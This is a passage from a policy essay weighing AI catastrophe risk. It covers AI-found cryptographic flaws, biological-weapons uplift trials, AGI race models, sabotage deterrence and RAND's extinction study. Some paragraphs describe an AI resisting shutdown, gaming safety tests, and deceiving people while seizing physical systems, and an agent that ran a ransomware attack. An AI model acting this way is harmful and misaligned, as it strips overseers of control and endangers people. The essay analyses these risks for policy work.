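This discovery is separate from the work in four papers that Anthropic published the same week, on November 30. Those papers concern lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the post-quantum standards. One described an attack that would need a quantum computer and, even then, an impossible number of operations. News reports on December 2, including *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), linked the NSA's warning to those papers, but the companies have since explained that the government meant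 the unpublished weaknesses.

An attacker would need the secret method, or a comparable model and the expertise to rediscover it. A few intelligence services might manage that. Two companies found the weaknesses independently, which suggests that a third developer could, possibly outside the United States. Defenders must replace the affected encryption wherever it is used, and the most important federal systems have until 2030 to finish. Replacing it will not protect messages already copied, and the NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted data now in the hope of reading it later.

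Skeptics can point out that the warning came early and that part of the defense was already in place. About 70 percent of British internet traffic uses post-quantum encryption, according to Whitehouse, and many users received it through automatic updates.

### Measured help with biological weapons

Only a small group would need to adopt Mitre's "malicious mentor," so its effect depends on how much it would help them. Researchers measure this as uplift, the difference in performance between people who have an AI model and similar people who have only ordinary resources such as the internet.

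The uplift from AI is large on written and computer-based tasks. In a small trial that Anthropic reported in May 2025, participants using Claude Opus 4 averaged 63 percent on a written planning exercise about acquiring biological weapons, compared with 25 percent for those with only the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices without it (95 percent confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9).

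The uplift was much smaller when people had to do the work by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomized trial that the research group Active Site ran with 153 novices in a real laboratory. About 5 percent of those with AI completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with about 7 percent of those with only the internet. That is a difference of one person, too small to support a conclusion either way. Across individual tasks, AI made success an estimated 1.4 times as likely, but the interval of 0.74 to 2.62 includes both no effect and a substantial one.

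The trial showed that mid-2025 models helped novices much more with knowledge than with laboratory skill. This may not hold for late-2026 models, which the trial did not test, or for people with scientific training, who already have some of the skills the novices lacked.

Security officials are more alarmed than the laboratory result would suggest. At the launch of the IST survey, Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security said that 70 percent of respondents thought AI already meaningfully raised the risk of biological weapons development. This surprised her because she hears less agreement from people who have worked in laboratories (Mauro 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*).

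### Where the skeptics' replies hold

Skeptics answer that defenders get the same tools. This is true of large software companies, which perhaps benefit more than the public figures show, since the public doesn't see most of the repairs they make to their own code. It may also be true of everyone in the long run. Curl's result suggests that a given generation of models can run short of flaws to find in well-maintained code, though a better model may find more.

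The reply is weaker for organizations that have neither security staff nor modern equipment. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute made this point at the same launch, citing water, rural power and municipal systems, and proposed a program to give such defenders trusted access to the tools. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* reports that Britain's NCSC wants to build a national system of AI agents to find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure, but such a system will arrive only as fast as institutions can build it.

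Estimates of how much time defenders have vary widely. In August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026)). Several of these companies sell security products. The NCSC, which has no products to sell, expects AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years (NCSC's *Cyber chief*). Many public bodies could not finish a normal procurement cycle in either timeframe.

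The claim that physical steps still slow attackers is strongest for biological weapons and anything else that someone has to build. It does not apply to stealing data or locking up a hospital's files. A cyberattack on a power station is a mixed case, because the attacker can get in with software alone but must understand the machinery to cause lasting damage.

Skeptics also say that harm so far has been limited. VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, which is evidence against the idea that every discovery leads to an attack. But the count covers flaws that defenders found and reported first, and leaves out any that attackers found themselves with AI. Criminals have used AI agents in at least one documented case. The law firm Mishcon de Reya describes JADEPUFFER, a ransomware operation in which an agent carried out many stages of the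 attack by itself, using well-known methods.

Eight months without a disaster is also a short record. Suppose that in April an analyst thought it equally likely that AI added no risk of a catastrophic cyberattack and that it added a 25 percent chance of one each year. Even at the higher risk, eight months without such an attack would be 83 percent likely, so the analyst should now put the chance that AI added no risk at about 55 percent, up from 50. The number of flaws attackers exploit each quarter before a fix exists would be more informative, since it should rise if criminals and spies are using these models to find flaws of their own.

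## Judging whether being first would give a lasting advantage

The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 show why a state might want a capability first. A government that alone knew how to exploit such a flaw might read messages its rivals thought were safe. But that advantage might not last, since the two companies found weaknesses separately.

A first-mover advantage is a lasting lead that a state or company gains by reaching a capability first. Aschenbrenner wrote in his 2024 essay that superintelligence would be militarily decisive, and he compared a lead of one to three years with the American-led coalition's superiority over Iraq in 1991. If he is right, racing is worth almost any expense or risk.

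The claim that the first state to reach AGI wins for good has four premises:

1. There is a clear threshold, so that one state can be said to have arrived first.
2. Crossing it makes the lead grow.
3. Rivals cannot copy the achievement quickly.
4. The leader can turn its lead into power before rivals catch up or stop it.

### A race without a finish line

The White House's July 2025 action plan treats AI as a race against China. Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief from 2021 to 2023, rejects that view in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026). He sees several competitions: over the most advanced models, over chips and data centers, over whose technology other countries adopt, and over the use of AI in robots, factories and weapons. A lead in one does not automatically bring a lead in the others. Kahl thinks the most likely result is "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity," in which American firms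 sell the best AI services while Chinese firms spread cheaper technology abroad and build AI into machines.

Arbel and Tokson (2026) conclude in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that, without a finish line, a state could win the race for good only by using a temporary lead to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research, or threaten it with annihilation.

The lack of a threshold weakens the claim less than these authors suggest. The coalition that beat Iraq was far enough ahead to win without having crossed a threshold, and a state could gradually gain a lead that large in AI. The first premise can therefore be false while the other three are true. But without a threshold, rivals cannot easily tell when a lead is becoming dangerous.

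### Whether a lead would feed itself

Arbel and Tokson think self-improving AI would bring a durable lead only if its growth were exponential, and they expect diminishing returns instead. But a durable lead would require faster than exponential growth. Software efficiency already grows exponentially, and under steady exponential growth a rival six months behind always has the same fraction of the leader's efficiency. The gap widens only if each doubling comes faster than the last, which requires the returns to research effort, *r*, to be above 1.

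The table uses the three values of *r* from earlier and a first doubling that takes 4.5 months. In this scenario, the leader's AI takes over all research, and the follower's AI does the same six months later with equal computing power.

| *r* | Leader's advantage after its ninth doubling |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.3 times the follower's efficiency |
| 1.0 | 2.5 times |
| 1.4 | 50 times |

Even in the last row, the follower reaches the leader's level six months later. The feedback loop alone gives the leader a short period of great superiority, and the lead becomes permanent only if the leader uses that period to stop the follower.

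Unequal computing power could make the leader's advantage last longer. Kahl reports that American firms control roughly 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese firms around 10 percent. When AI does the research, chips determine how many AI researchers a country can run, so a follower with a seventh of the chips would fall further behind. Arbel and Tokson counter that hardware, industrial capacity and electricity will ultimately set the limits, and that American labs' competitors may have advantages in those areas.

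### How quickly rivals copy

The best Chinese models are close behind the best American ones. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) puts China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model that anyone can download, about three months behind the best closed models on sale. At METR's latest doubling time for task length, a model three months behind would handle tasks a little over half as long as the leading models can. The gap is wider in cybersecurity, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) puts open-weight models six to seven months behind.

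The lag between leading AI developers and their competitors has not obviously grown as AI has begun to speed up research. In January 2025, four months after OpenAI released o1, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable reasoning model, R1. OpenAI had said little about its methods, but Arbel and Tokson argue that competitors learned from the release itself that the approach worked.

Some developers copy more directly through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to Arbel and Tokson, Anthropic documented campaigns by three Chinese companies that made more than 16 million exchanges with its models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September 2026, three U.S. security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026) quotes a U.S.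 official who said Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Rivals could also catch up through theft. Miles Brundage, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, cites RAND's finding that leading AI companies are years away from reliable protection against sophisticated state hackers. He expects other states to stay close behind the United States, limited mainly by their computing power for adapting and running AI.

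These lags come from a period when American companies sold access to their best models. A company or government that kept an AGI to itself would give rivals no outputs to distill and no public proof that its approach worked. Companies already have stronger unreleased models, so the lag behind their internal models is longer than three months. Rivals could still steal a secret AGI or find the method independently.

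Some technological leads have lasted for decades. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips with extreme ultraviolet light. Both depend on factories, heavy investment and know-how that engineers cannot easily write down. AI methods, however, spread through papers, public access to models and the hiring of researchers. This suggests a lead in chips should last longer than a lead in algorithms.

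Anthropic makes a similar bet. It argues that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they stopped China from evading chip controls and distilling American models. Anthropic would profit from both measures. Its figure is also a projection of what enforcement might achieve, whereas the three-month lag was measured.

### Turning a lead into power

James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that even a state that got well ahead could not conquer a nuclear-armed rival. To do so, it would have to destroy the rival's nuclear weapons in one strike or build a nearly perfect defense against them.

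An attacker attempting a disarming strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles, and get thousands of uncertain steps right in an operation it could not rehearse. The defender could add decoys, move its forces at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. A state that faced perfect missile defense could smuggle small bombs into the other country in advance.

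Fearon's example is North Korea, which has 7 percent as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, but is quite secure against invasion because it has nuclear weapons. He compares conventional war to wrestling, in which the stronger side can throw the weaker, and a nuclear crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk. Economic growth from AGI would not help much in such a crisis.

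This is a strong argument against permanent military dominance, but it does not rule out smaller gains. Fearon concedes that better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He also grants that a one-sided ability to remove an enemy's hackers and shut down its military communications could greatly strengthen conventional operations, at least in the short run. A short lead could then have lasting results, because an island seized during a six-month advantage would not return to its earlier status when the advantage ended. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing makes a Taiwan crisis more likely to become a war.

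*Superpowers and AGI*, which Jacob Stokes wrote for CNAS, looks beyond military force. He identifies five ways in which AGI could change the balance of power:

- faster economic growth
- influence over the global information environment
- new military capabilities
- large-scale loss of control
- political effects that follow from the others

To give a state power, an AGI would have to do specific valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, and Stokes thinks this could sometimes prove unworkable. Militaries would also need time to adopt it. The risk of losing control is a reason to doubt that being first is always good, since the first state to build AGI would have no one else's experience to learn from.

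Stokes also advises Washington to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first, which makes sense only if a country that is behind can copy the leader's technology.

### Sabotaging the leader

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI's Alexandr Wang argue that rivals would sabotage any state that made an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, without waiting to see whether its lead was permanent. The sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. They call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the AI superpowers. Under MAIM, no state gains a lasting lead, because rivals would disable its project first.

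Critics doubt that states could observe each other's AI progress well enough for MAIM to work. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that this is harder than MAIM's proposers admit. METR's work at Anthropic supports the argument, because even with inside access its staff could only narrow the company's speed-up to between about 1.3 and 3 times. A foreign intelligence service would usually know less, so a state might strike a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

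A second problem is escalation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) favors deterrence over racing because deterrence would slow both sides. But if developers learned to protect their projects against hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of missile strikes would remain to deter them, which the paper calls "a dangerously unstable situation."

Karl Mueller of RAND, also in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, explains why retaliation might not deter the side that is behind. A state losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own AI projects to destroy a better one, as a chess player would trade a rook for a queen. An attacker that expects to stay hidden has even less reason to fear retaliation. Wildeford is also doubtful in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

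Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. They argue that governments will be tempted to sabotage their rivals whether or not anyone endorses MAIM, and that the task is to make the resulting standoff stable. This prediction about motives is plausible, but it does not show how a government would know when to act.

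Mueller shares Mitre's worry about false beliefs, and advises a state that is ahead not to exaggerate AGI's military potential to a nervous rival. By this reasoning, public claims that the first state to reach AGI will dominate the others could provoke an attack. Mueller prefers the Rideout strategy he set out with Frelinger, which is to make American AI resilient enough to survive an attack.

### RAND's model of the race

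*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) simplifies the race to a game between two countries.

- Each country chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that gives less attention to safety. Neither knows what the other will choose.
- Exactly one country builds AGI first. It receives a benefit *A*, and the other receives a smaller benefit *B* from using AGI later. The first-mover advantage is *A* − *B*.
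- If both choose the same pace, each has a 50 percent chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*.
- If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c*, the expected harm from rushed AGI through misuse, loss of control or war.

If both hold back, each can expect 0.5*A* + 0.5*B*. A country that accelerates alone can expect (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c*, so its expected gain from breaking away is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*.

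If the rival is already accelerating, the harm *c* comes either way and drops out of the comparison. Speeding up then gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), which is always positive. Accelerating is therefore each side's best choice, whatever the other does, when

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries accelerate though both would be better off if neither did. If *c* is larger than the left side, it is a coordination game, in which mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable. The table shows three cases with invented numbers, all with *A* = 100 and *x* = 0.3.

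| | Both hold back | One accelerates alone (its payoff / the rival's) | Both accelerate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large lead, small danger (*B* = 40, *c* = 5) | 70 | 77 / 53 | 65 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Large lead, large danger (*B* = 40, *c* = 20) | 70 | 62 / 38 | 50 | Coordination game |
| Fast copying, small danger (*B* = 80, *c* = 5) | 90 | 89 / 81 | 85 | Coordination game |

Fast copying raises *B*, because the second country gets most of the benefit soon afterward. In the table, this removes the dilemma, as does a fourfold increase in the danger. An analyst who expects rivals to copy quickly and one who fears rushed AGI can therefore give the same advice for different reasons.

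Restraint in a coordination game still requires trust. Given the payoffs, a country should hold back only if it thinks the probability that its rival will too is greater than (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)/*c*. This threshold is 60 percent in the second row and 80 percent in the third. Abraham and colleagues stress verification for this reason.

They also let the game run over many rounds, with a probability *p* that AGI does not arrive in a given round and smaller payoffs along the way. Cooperation is easier when AGI seems far off, provided that the cautious pace yields more in the meantime. In the first row, a player gains 7 by breaking away. If AGI has an even chance of arriving each round, the cautious pace must yield 7 more per round to deter this, but if the chance is one in ten, it must yield only about 0.8 more. Companies that earn money by releasing the best model first may earn less by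 being cautious, and then AGI being far off would not be enough to make cooperation easier.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a different model and reaches a bleaker result. In a nuclear standoff, the more destructive a war would be, the more a leader would need to gain from striking first, because waiting keeps the peace. In an AGI race, waiting does nothing to stop a rival from causing the disaster, so the expected damage gives neither country a reason to hold back. The same is true in the RAND model when the rival is already accelerating, but that model also allows for a rival that might hold back.

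Abraham and colleagues list many simplifications in their model. It assumes that AGI will certainly arrive, that the two countries have identical stakes and see the risks alike, and that governments control their companies. It omits third countries and any advantage a second mover might gain by learning from the leader's mistakes. It treats one accelerating country as just as dangerous as two, and it combines the benefits of inventing AGI with those of adopting it, although Horowitz and Kahn's case depends on separating them. It also omits sabotage. A planner can use the formula to identify which estimates are needed, but not to decide whether to race.

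### Whether China is racing

One of those estimates is the chance that Beijing would hold back. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that China did not appear to be racing for AGI. Most of its influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent, its leaders had put adoption first, and there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. Horowitz and Kahn also observed the priority on adoption. In Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's view, the real race was among American companies, which used the prospect of Chinese AGI to argue against regulation.

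A year later, Stokes was less certain. He wrote that AGI was moving up Beijing's list of priorities but was not the guiding goal it is in Silicon Valley, and might never become one. A CNAS (2026) report from June points out that the party-state treats AI as a tool of statecraft in every part of its competition with the United States. Both can be true, because a government can want AI for censorship, weapons and exports without trying to be the first to build AGI.

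Mueller suggests that China might choose to be a "fast follower," letting the Americans do the expensive pioneering work, stealing or copying the results, and counting on putting them to use before the Americans do. Chinese leaders might also doubt that the US government could control an AGI built by a private company. As a fast follower, China would have little reason to sabotage American labs and much reason to spy on them.

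In the RAND model, an analyst who thinks Beijing is 70 percent likely to hold back should favor restraint in the second row of the table but not in the third, where the required confidence is 80 percent. Talks could raise the analyst's confidence. Chinese and U.S. leaders agreed at their May 2026 summit to start a government dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy.

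### How the dispute cuts across the camps

You can't tell from an analyst's AGI forecast whether they favor racing. In an essay republished by Kritik Bakis, Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman treat how easy it is to catch up as a separate question from whether superintelligence is coming.

| Author | Expected timing | Does being first bring a lasting advantage? | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | AGI plausible by 2027 | Yes | Race, and guard the labs' secrets |
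| Brundage | AI does almost all computer work better and more cheaply by the end of 2027 | There are benefits to being first, but other states will be close behind | Agree on safety standards and verify them, partly by tracking chips |
| Kreps | AGI in 15 to 30 years | Her argument does not need it | Move quickly and openly |
| Fearon | His argument does not depend on timing | Not against a nuclear-armed state | Avoid intensive arms racing |
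| Stokes | Takes no view | Not automatically | Deny China American technology, and keep talking |

Brundage opposes an unrestrained race even though he expects AGI soon. He notes that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allow the company to relax its safeguards if competitors do. Kreps wants speed even though she expects AGI to take a long time, but she assumes that governments can follow each other's progress through published tests and computing use. A secret race would remove the clarity she expects speed to bring.

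Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in a chapter of the same volume, expect AGI around the early to mid-2030s. They think any lead would be too short and too uncertain to tempt a state into reshaping the world order. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would keep military AI visibly distinct from civilian AI, for example by using special hardware. They also assume that breakthroughs will stay fairly public because companies lead the field. That assumption is harder to believe now that two companies are withholding their most sensitive discoveries.

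Analysts also disagree about chip controls, but not simply according to whether they expect AGI soon or a single winner. The United States imposed its main restrictions on advanced chips for China in October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and someone who thinks AGI is decades away can support them because ordinary military AI also needs chips. Kahl rejects the idea of a single winner but sees a danger in the Trump administration's decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) bases its case against arms control on AI's potential to amplify a state's power, which does not require the AI race to have an end point.

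On the other side, The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* argues that export controls are losing their effect, because the American lead in frontier models has shrunk from more than a year to two or three months despite them. But the lead might have shrunk further without the controls, so this does not show what they achieved. Better evidence would be how many advanced chips Chinese developers obtain and whether shortages delay their models. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centers has only about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest. Chinese companies have so far stayed close behind despite that shortage, but it would hold them back more if AI did most of the research.

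## Weighing a catastrophe that has never happened

In RAND's model of the race, the case for restraint depends on *c*, the expected harm from rushed AGI. Nobody can measure *c*, because AI has never caused a catastrophe and there is no past rate to estimate it from. Two analysts who agree on every fact about current models can still assign it very different values.

In 1942, Arthur Compton, a leader of the American bomb project, faced a similar problem. He had to estimate the probability that the first atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and then decide whether to go ahead. The foreword to the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues compares AI policy to his decision. Nobody had ever exploded such a bomb, but the physicists had a tested theory that let them calculate whether burning nitrogen would lose heat faster than it produced it.

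No comparable theory predicts how a system more capable than people would behave. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) calls the science of loss of control "nascent." She writes that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that training may have taught models only to do well on the safety tests that companies report. She finds it hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months.

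Because no AI catastrophe has happened, both camps have to rely on argument. The concerned camp reasons that an AI pursuing a goal has reason to avoid being switched off, that developers cannot reliably tell what goals their systems have, and that more capable systems will be harder to stop. Skeptics answer that nobody has observed this whole sequence and that an argument with many steps can fail at any of them. The two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study could state each other's reasoning, yet their final median estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 were 20 percent for the concerned group and 0.12 percent for the skeptics. They disagreed about how much weight to give an argument that nobody can check against a record, and more data on current models does not settle that.

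Public estimates vary just as widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the probability of doom at 99.99 percent. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, calls any figure a wild guess and thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some people who give estimates mean extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control, so a planner should find out which event each number refers to before comparing them.

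### Four decision rules

Expected value is the chance of an outcome multiplied by its size. A 1 percent chance of an event that kills ten million people has an expected toll of 100,000. The method lets a planner compare rare disasters with common ones and estimate what a precaution is worth. A measure that cut that risk by a tenth would save 10,000 lives on average. But the result depends on the probability used, and the two medians from the 2023 study would give expected tolls that differ by a factor of more than 160.

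Worst-case planning means preparing for the worst outcome without first estimating how likely it is. Nuclear strategists planned this way during the Cold War. No state had launched a nuclear attack on a nuclear-armed rival, but the United States kept submarines at sea and bombers on alert so that enough weapons would survive an attack to retaliate. CNAS's *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly argues that uncertainty about AGI does not excuse policymakers from guarding against the worst outcomes.

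The nuclear preparations also made an attack less likely, because Moscow could see that it would face retaliation. Preparing for AI misuse might deter a hostile state in the same way, but losing control of an AI system may not involve an adversary who could be deterred.

Worst-case planning is also difficult because people disagree about what the worst case is. Lindsay gives an extreme example, in which two men trying to avoid different catastrophes reach opposite policies. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky expects superhuman AI to kill everyone, so he wants an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs. The investor Peter Thiel fears that such warnings will lead to a global tyranny, which in Lindsay's account becomes a case for surveillance states and military competition.

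A plausibility floor is a level of probability or evidence below which planners ignore a risk. Lindsay in effect places AGI below such a floor. He grants that its chance is not precisely zero, but only in the sense that quantum mechanics also allows the planet to turn into a giant baby. Officials cannot plan for everything, so every ministry has a floor, written or not.

A probability floor, below which planners ignore a risk, can mislead when analysts divide a danger into many scenarios. Suppose the floor is one in 1,000 and AI could cause a disaster in fifty independent ways, each with a one in 2,000 chance. Every scenario falls below the floor, but the chance that at least one happens is about 2.5 percent. Planners should therefore apply the floor to the total chance of disaster, not to each scenario.

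Acting only on warning signs means waiting for an observed event, such as an AI evading shutdown, before taking costly measures. This suits skeptics, who want demonstrations, and it avoids spending on dangers that never appear. It works only if a sign comes before the harm, someone recognizes it, and institutions respond in time. If each step is 80 percent likely, the plan has about a 50 percent chance of working.

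Recognizing the sign can be hard even for insiders. Even with private data, METR could conclude only that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. According to a security blogger's summary, rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), models scored too close to the top of Anthropic's best task-based tests for the tests to tell them apart. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists a change to the threshold itself, and a threshold that the company can change is a weaker safeguard than one set by an outsider.

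Participants in the Federation of American Scientists forum broadly agreed that uncertainty strengthens the case for early planning. This argument holds only if the danger could emerge faster than governments could respond, which they thought possible once systems act with more autonomy. If the danger would build slowly, uncertainty is a reason to keep monitoring it.

The table applies each rule to an event that would kill ten million people. The probabilities and the floor are invented.

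| Estimated chance | Expected deaths | Floor of one in 1,000 | Worst-case planning | Warning signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 100 | Ignore | Prepare now | Wait for a sign |
| 0.5% | 50,000 | Take seriously | Prepare now | Wait for a sign |
| 10% | 1,000,000 | Take seriously | Prepare now | Wait for a sign |

The last two columns do not change because those rules do not use the probability. Analysts can therefore support the same policy when their estimates differ ten-thousandfold, or disagree about what to do when they share an estimate. Someone trying to settle a dispute should find out which rule each person uses before arguing about percentages.

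### Tiny chances of vast harm

A well-known flaw of expected-value reasoning is that even a negligible chance of a large enough harm outweighs everything else. Suppose an analyst counts future generations and puts the loss from extinction at 10¹⁶ lives. A program with a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction would then be credited with saving 10,000 lives on average, as would any other program whose backers could claim the same odds. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger talks a man out of his wallet by promising an enormous reward.

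Skeptics are right that expected-value reasoning about an unprecedented catastrophe can justify anything, including programs with opposite aims. Planners who use it therefore need a safeguard, such as ignoring probabilities below a set floor or discounting estimates with little evidence behind them.

Concerned analysts reply that their probability estimates are not tiny. A quarter of the practitioners in the survey put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 10 percent or more. Even the median skeptic in the 2023 study put the odds at about one in 830, which is a billion times higher than one in a trillion. Pascal's mugging is absurd because it relies on far smaller probabilities than these. At these levels, the expected harm is large even if a planner counts only people alive today.

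Many people put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent, which answers the charge that the argument depends on tiny numbers but does not show that the larger numbers are right. These estimates are opinions that people formed by weighing the same uncheckable arguments, so they will not persuade a skeptic who thinks the true chance is close to zero.

An estimate very close to zero is also hard to justify. Suppose Lindsay is 99 percent sure that his philosophical case against AGI is sound, and would put the chance of a catastrophe at 10 percent if it were wrong. His overall estimate should then be at least 0.1 percent, which is the floor in the table. To go much lower, he would need to be nearly certain about a question philosophers have argued over for decades. Yampolskiy's 99.99 percent has the same problem, because it leaves only a one in 10,000 chance that anything in his reasoning is mistaken.

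### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

Such an argument is easier to check if it describes how the catastrophe would happen. A RAND team tried this in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team members, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, all began as skeptics. They set out to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

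They gave the AI three weapons.

- Nuclear war. Even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world, some people would probably survive. People are too numerous and dispersed to target directly, there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs.
- Engineered disease. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough to revive the species. A combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone. But the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves, after the people who ran its power stations and data centers had died.
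- Deliberate warming. Carbon dioxide would not be enough, because people could move toward the poles. But some industrial gases are far more potent and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic that people make each year, would leave nowhere habitable.

Vermeer's team did not rule out extinction, according to the conclusions quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). The team could not determine whether a pandemic was likely to cause extinction, and could not exclude it. It called the warming scenario "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis," although it was unclear how AI would help bring it about. These routes to extinction could also combine, for instance if nuclear strikes hit the places where people had survived a pandemic.

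In every scenario the AI would need four things: the aim of causing extinction, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and the ability to keep running without humans. How reassuring this is depends on whether the four are independent. If they were, and each had a 30 percent chance of coming about, the chance of all four would be 0.8 percent. If a very capable system that had one would almost certainly have the rest, the chance would be close to 30 percent. Skeptics tend to treat the four as independent, while people who expect superintelligence tend to think they would come together, and the RAND study does not settle which view is right.

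The standard was also demanding. A plague that killed all but 800,000 people would not meet it, though any defense ministry would consider that a catastrophe. Vermeer grants that a nuclear war launched by AI would be cataclysmic. A planner can use the study to rebut claims that extinction would be easy or accidental, but it provides little evidence about how likely a disaster on the scale of ten million deaths would be.

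In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), the Existential Risk Observatory made the related objection that an AI would not have to kill everyone to take control. In 1940, the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. Once in control, an AI could take as long as it liked to cause extinction. The group also saw no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to the three methods that RAND's staff could think of.

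The point about control is sound, and it means the RAND study does not address the danger that most worries the concerned camp. The comparison with Rotterdam is weaker. Germany had an army in the Netherlands that could occupy the country after the surrender, and an AI would need an equivalent. The objection about unimagined methods is hard to use because no study could answer it. A commenter on the post asked for one concrete example, and the group conceded in its own text that the dispute "hinges on whether one thinks a particular scenario is plausible or not."

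Vermeer rejects the argument that the possibility of extinction is reason enough to shut down AI development. He writes that a shutdown would make sense only if people cared little about the benefits of AI. He prefers measures such as reducing nuclear weapons, limiting potent greenhouse gases, improving pandemic surveillance and researching AI safety, which would also help against other dangers. He later continued to examine the subject as part of a team (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) that ran a "Robot Insurgency" exercise four times, in which participants had to advise the president on an AI crisis.

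### What practitioners estimate

The survey of 111 practitioners by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues includes the most detailed answers on risk from inside the security community.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Chance that AI operates outside human control within ten years | Median 33%, with the middle half between 15% and 75%; 87% of respondents said at least 10% |
| Chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than ten million people before 2050 | 26% of respondents said at least 10%; most gave a lower figure, typically 1% to 5% |
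| Chance that AI causes human extinction within 50 years | A majority said below 1% |
| Highest risk of catastrophe that society should accept for the benefits of AI leadership | 35% said below 1%; 26% said 5% or more; 24% were too uncertain to say |
| Whether reliable warning signs would come before an AGI-like system | 39% were confident, 5% very confident and 39% skeptical |

A briefing that quotes only the 33 percent median would suggest a consensus that does not exist, because the answers clustered near both ends and few respondents held a view near the median. The figure also refers to AI operating outside human control, a much milder outcome than doom. Respondents gave far lower odds for ten million deaths, so they evidently expect most losses of control to fall short of catastrophe.

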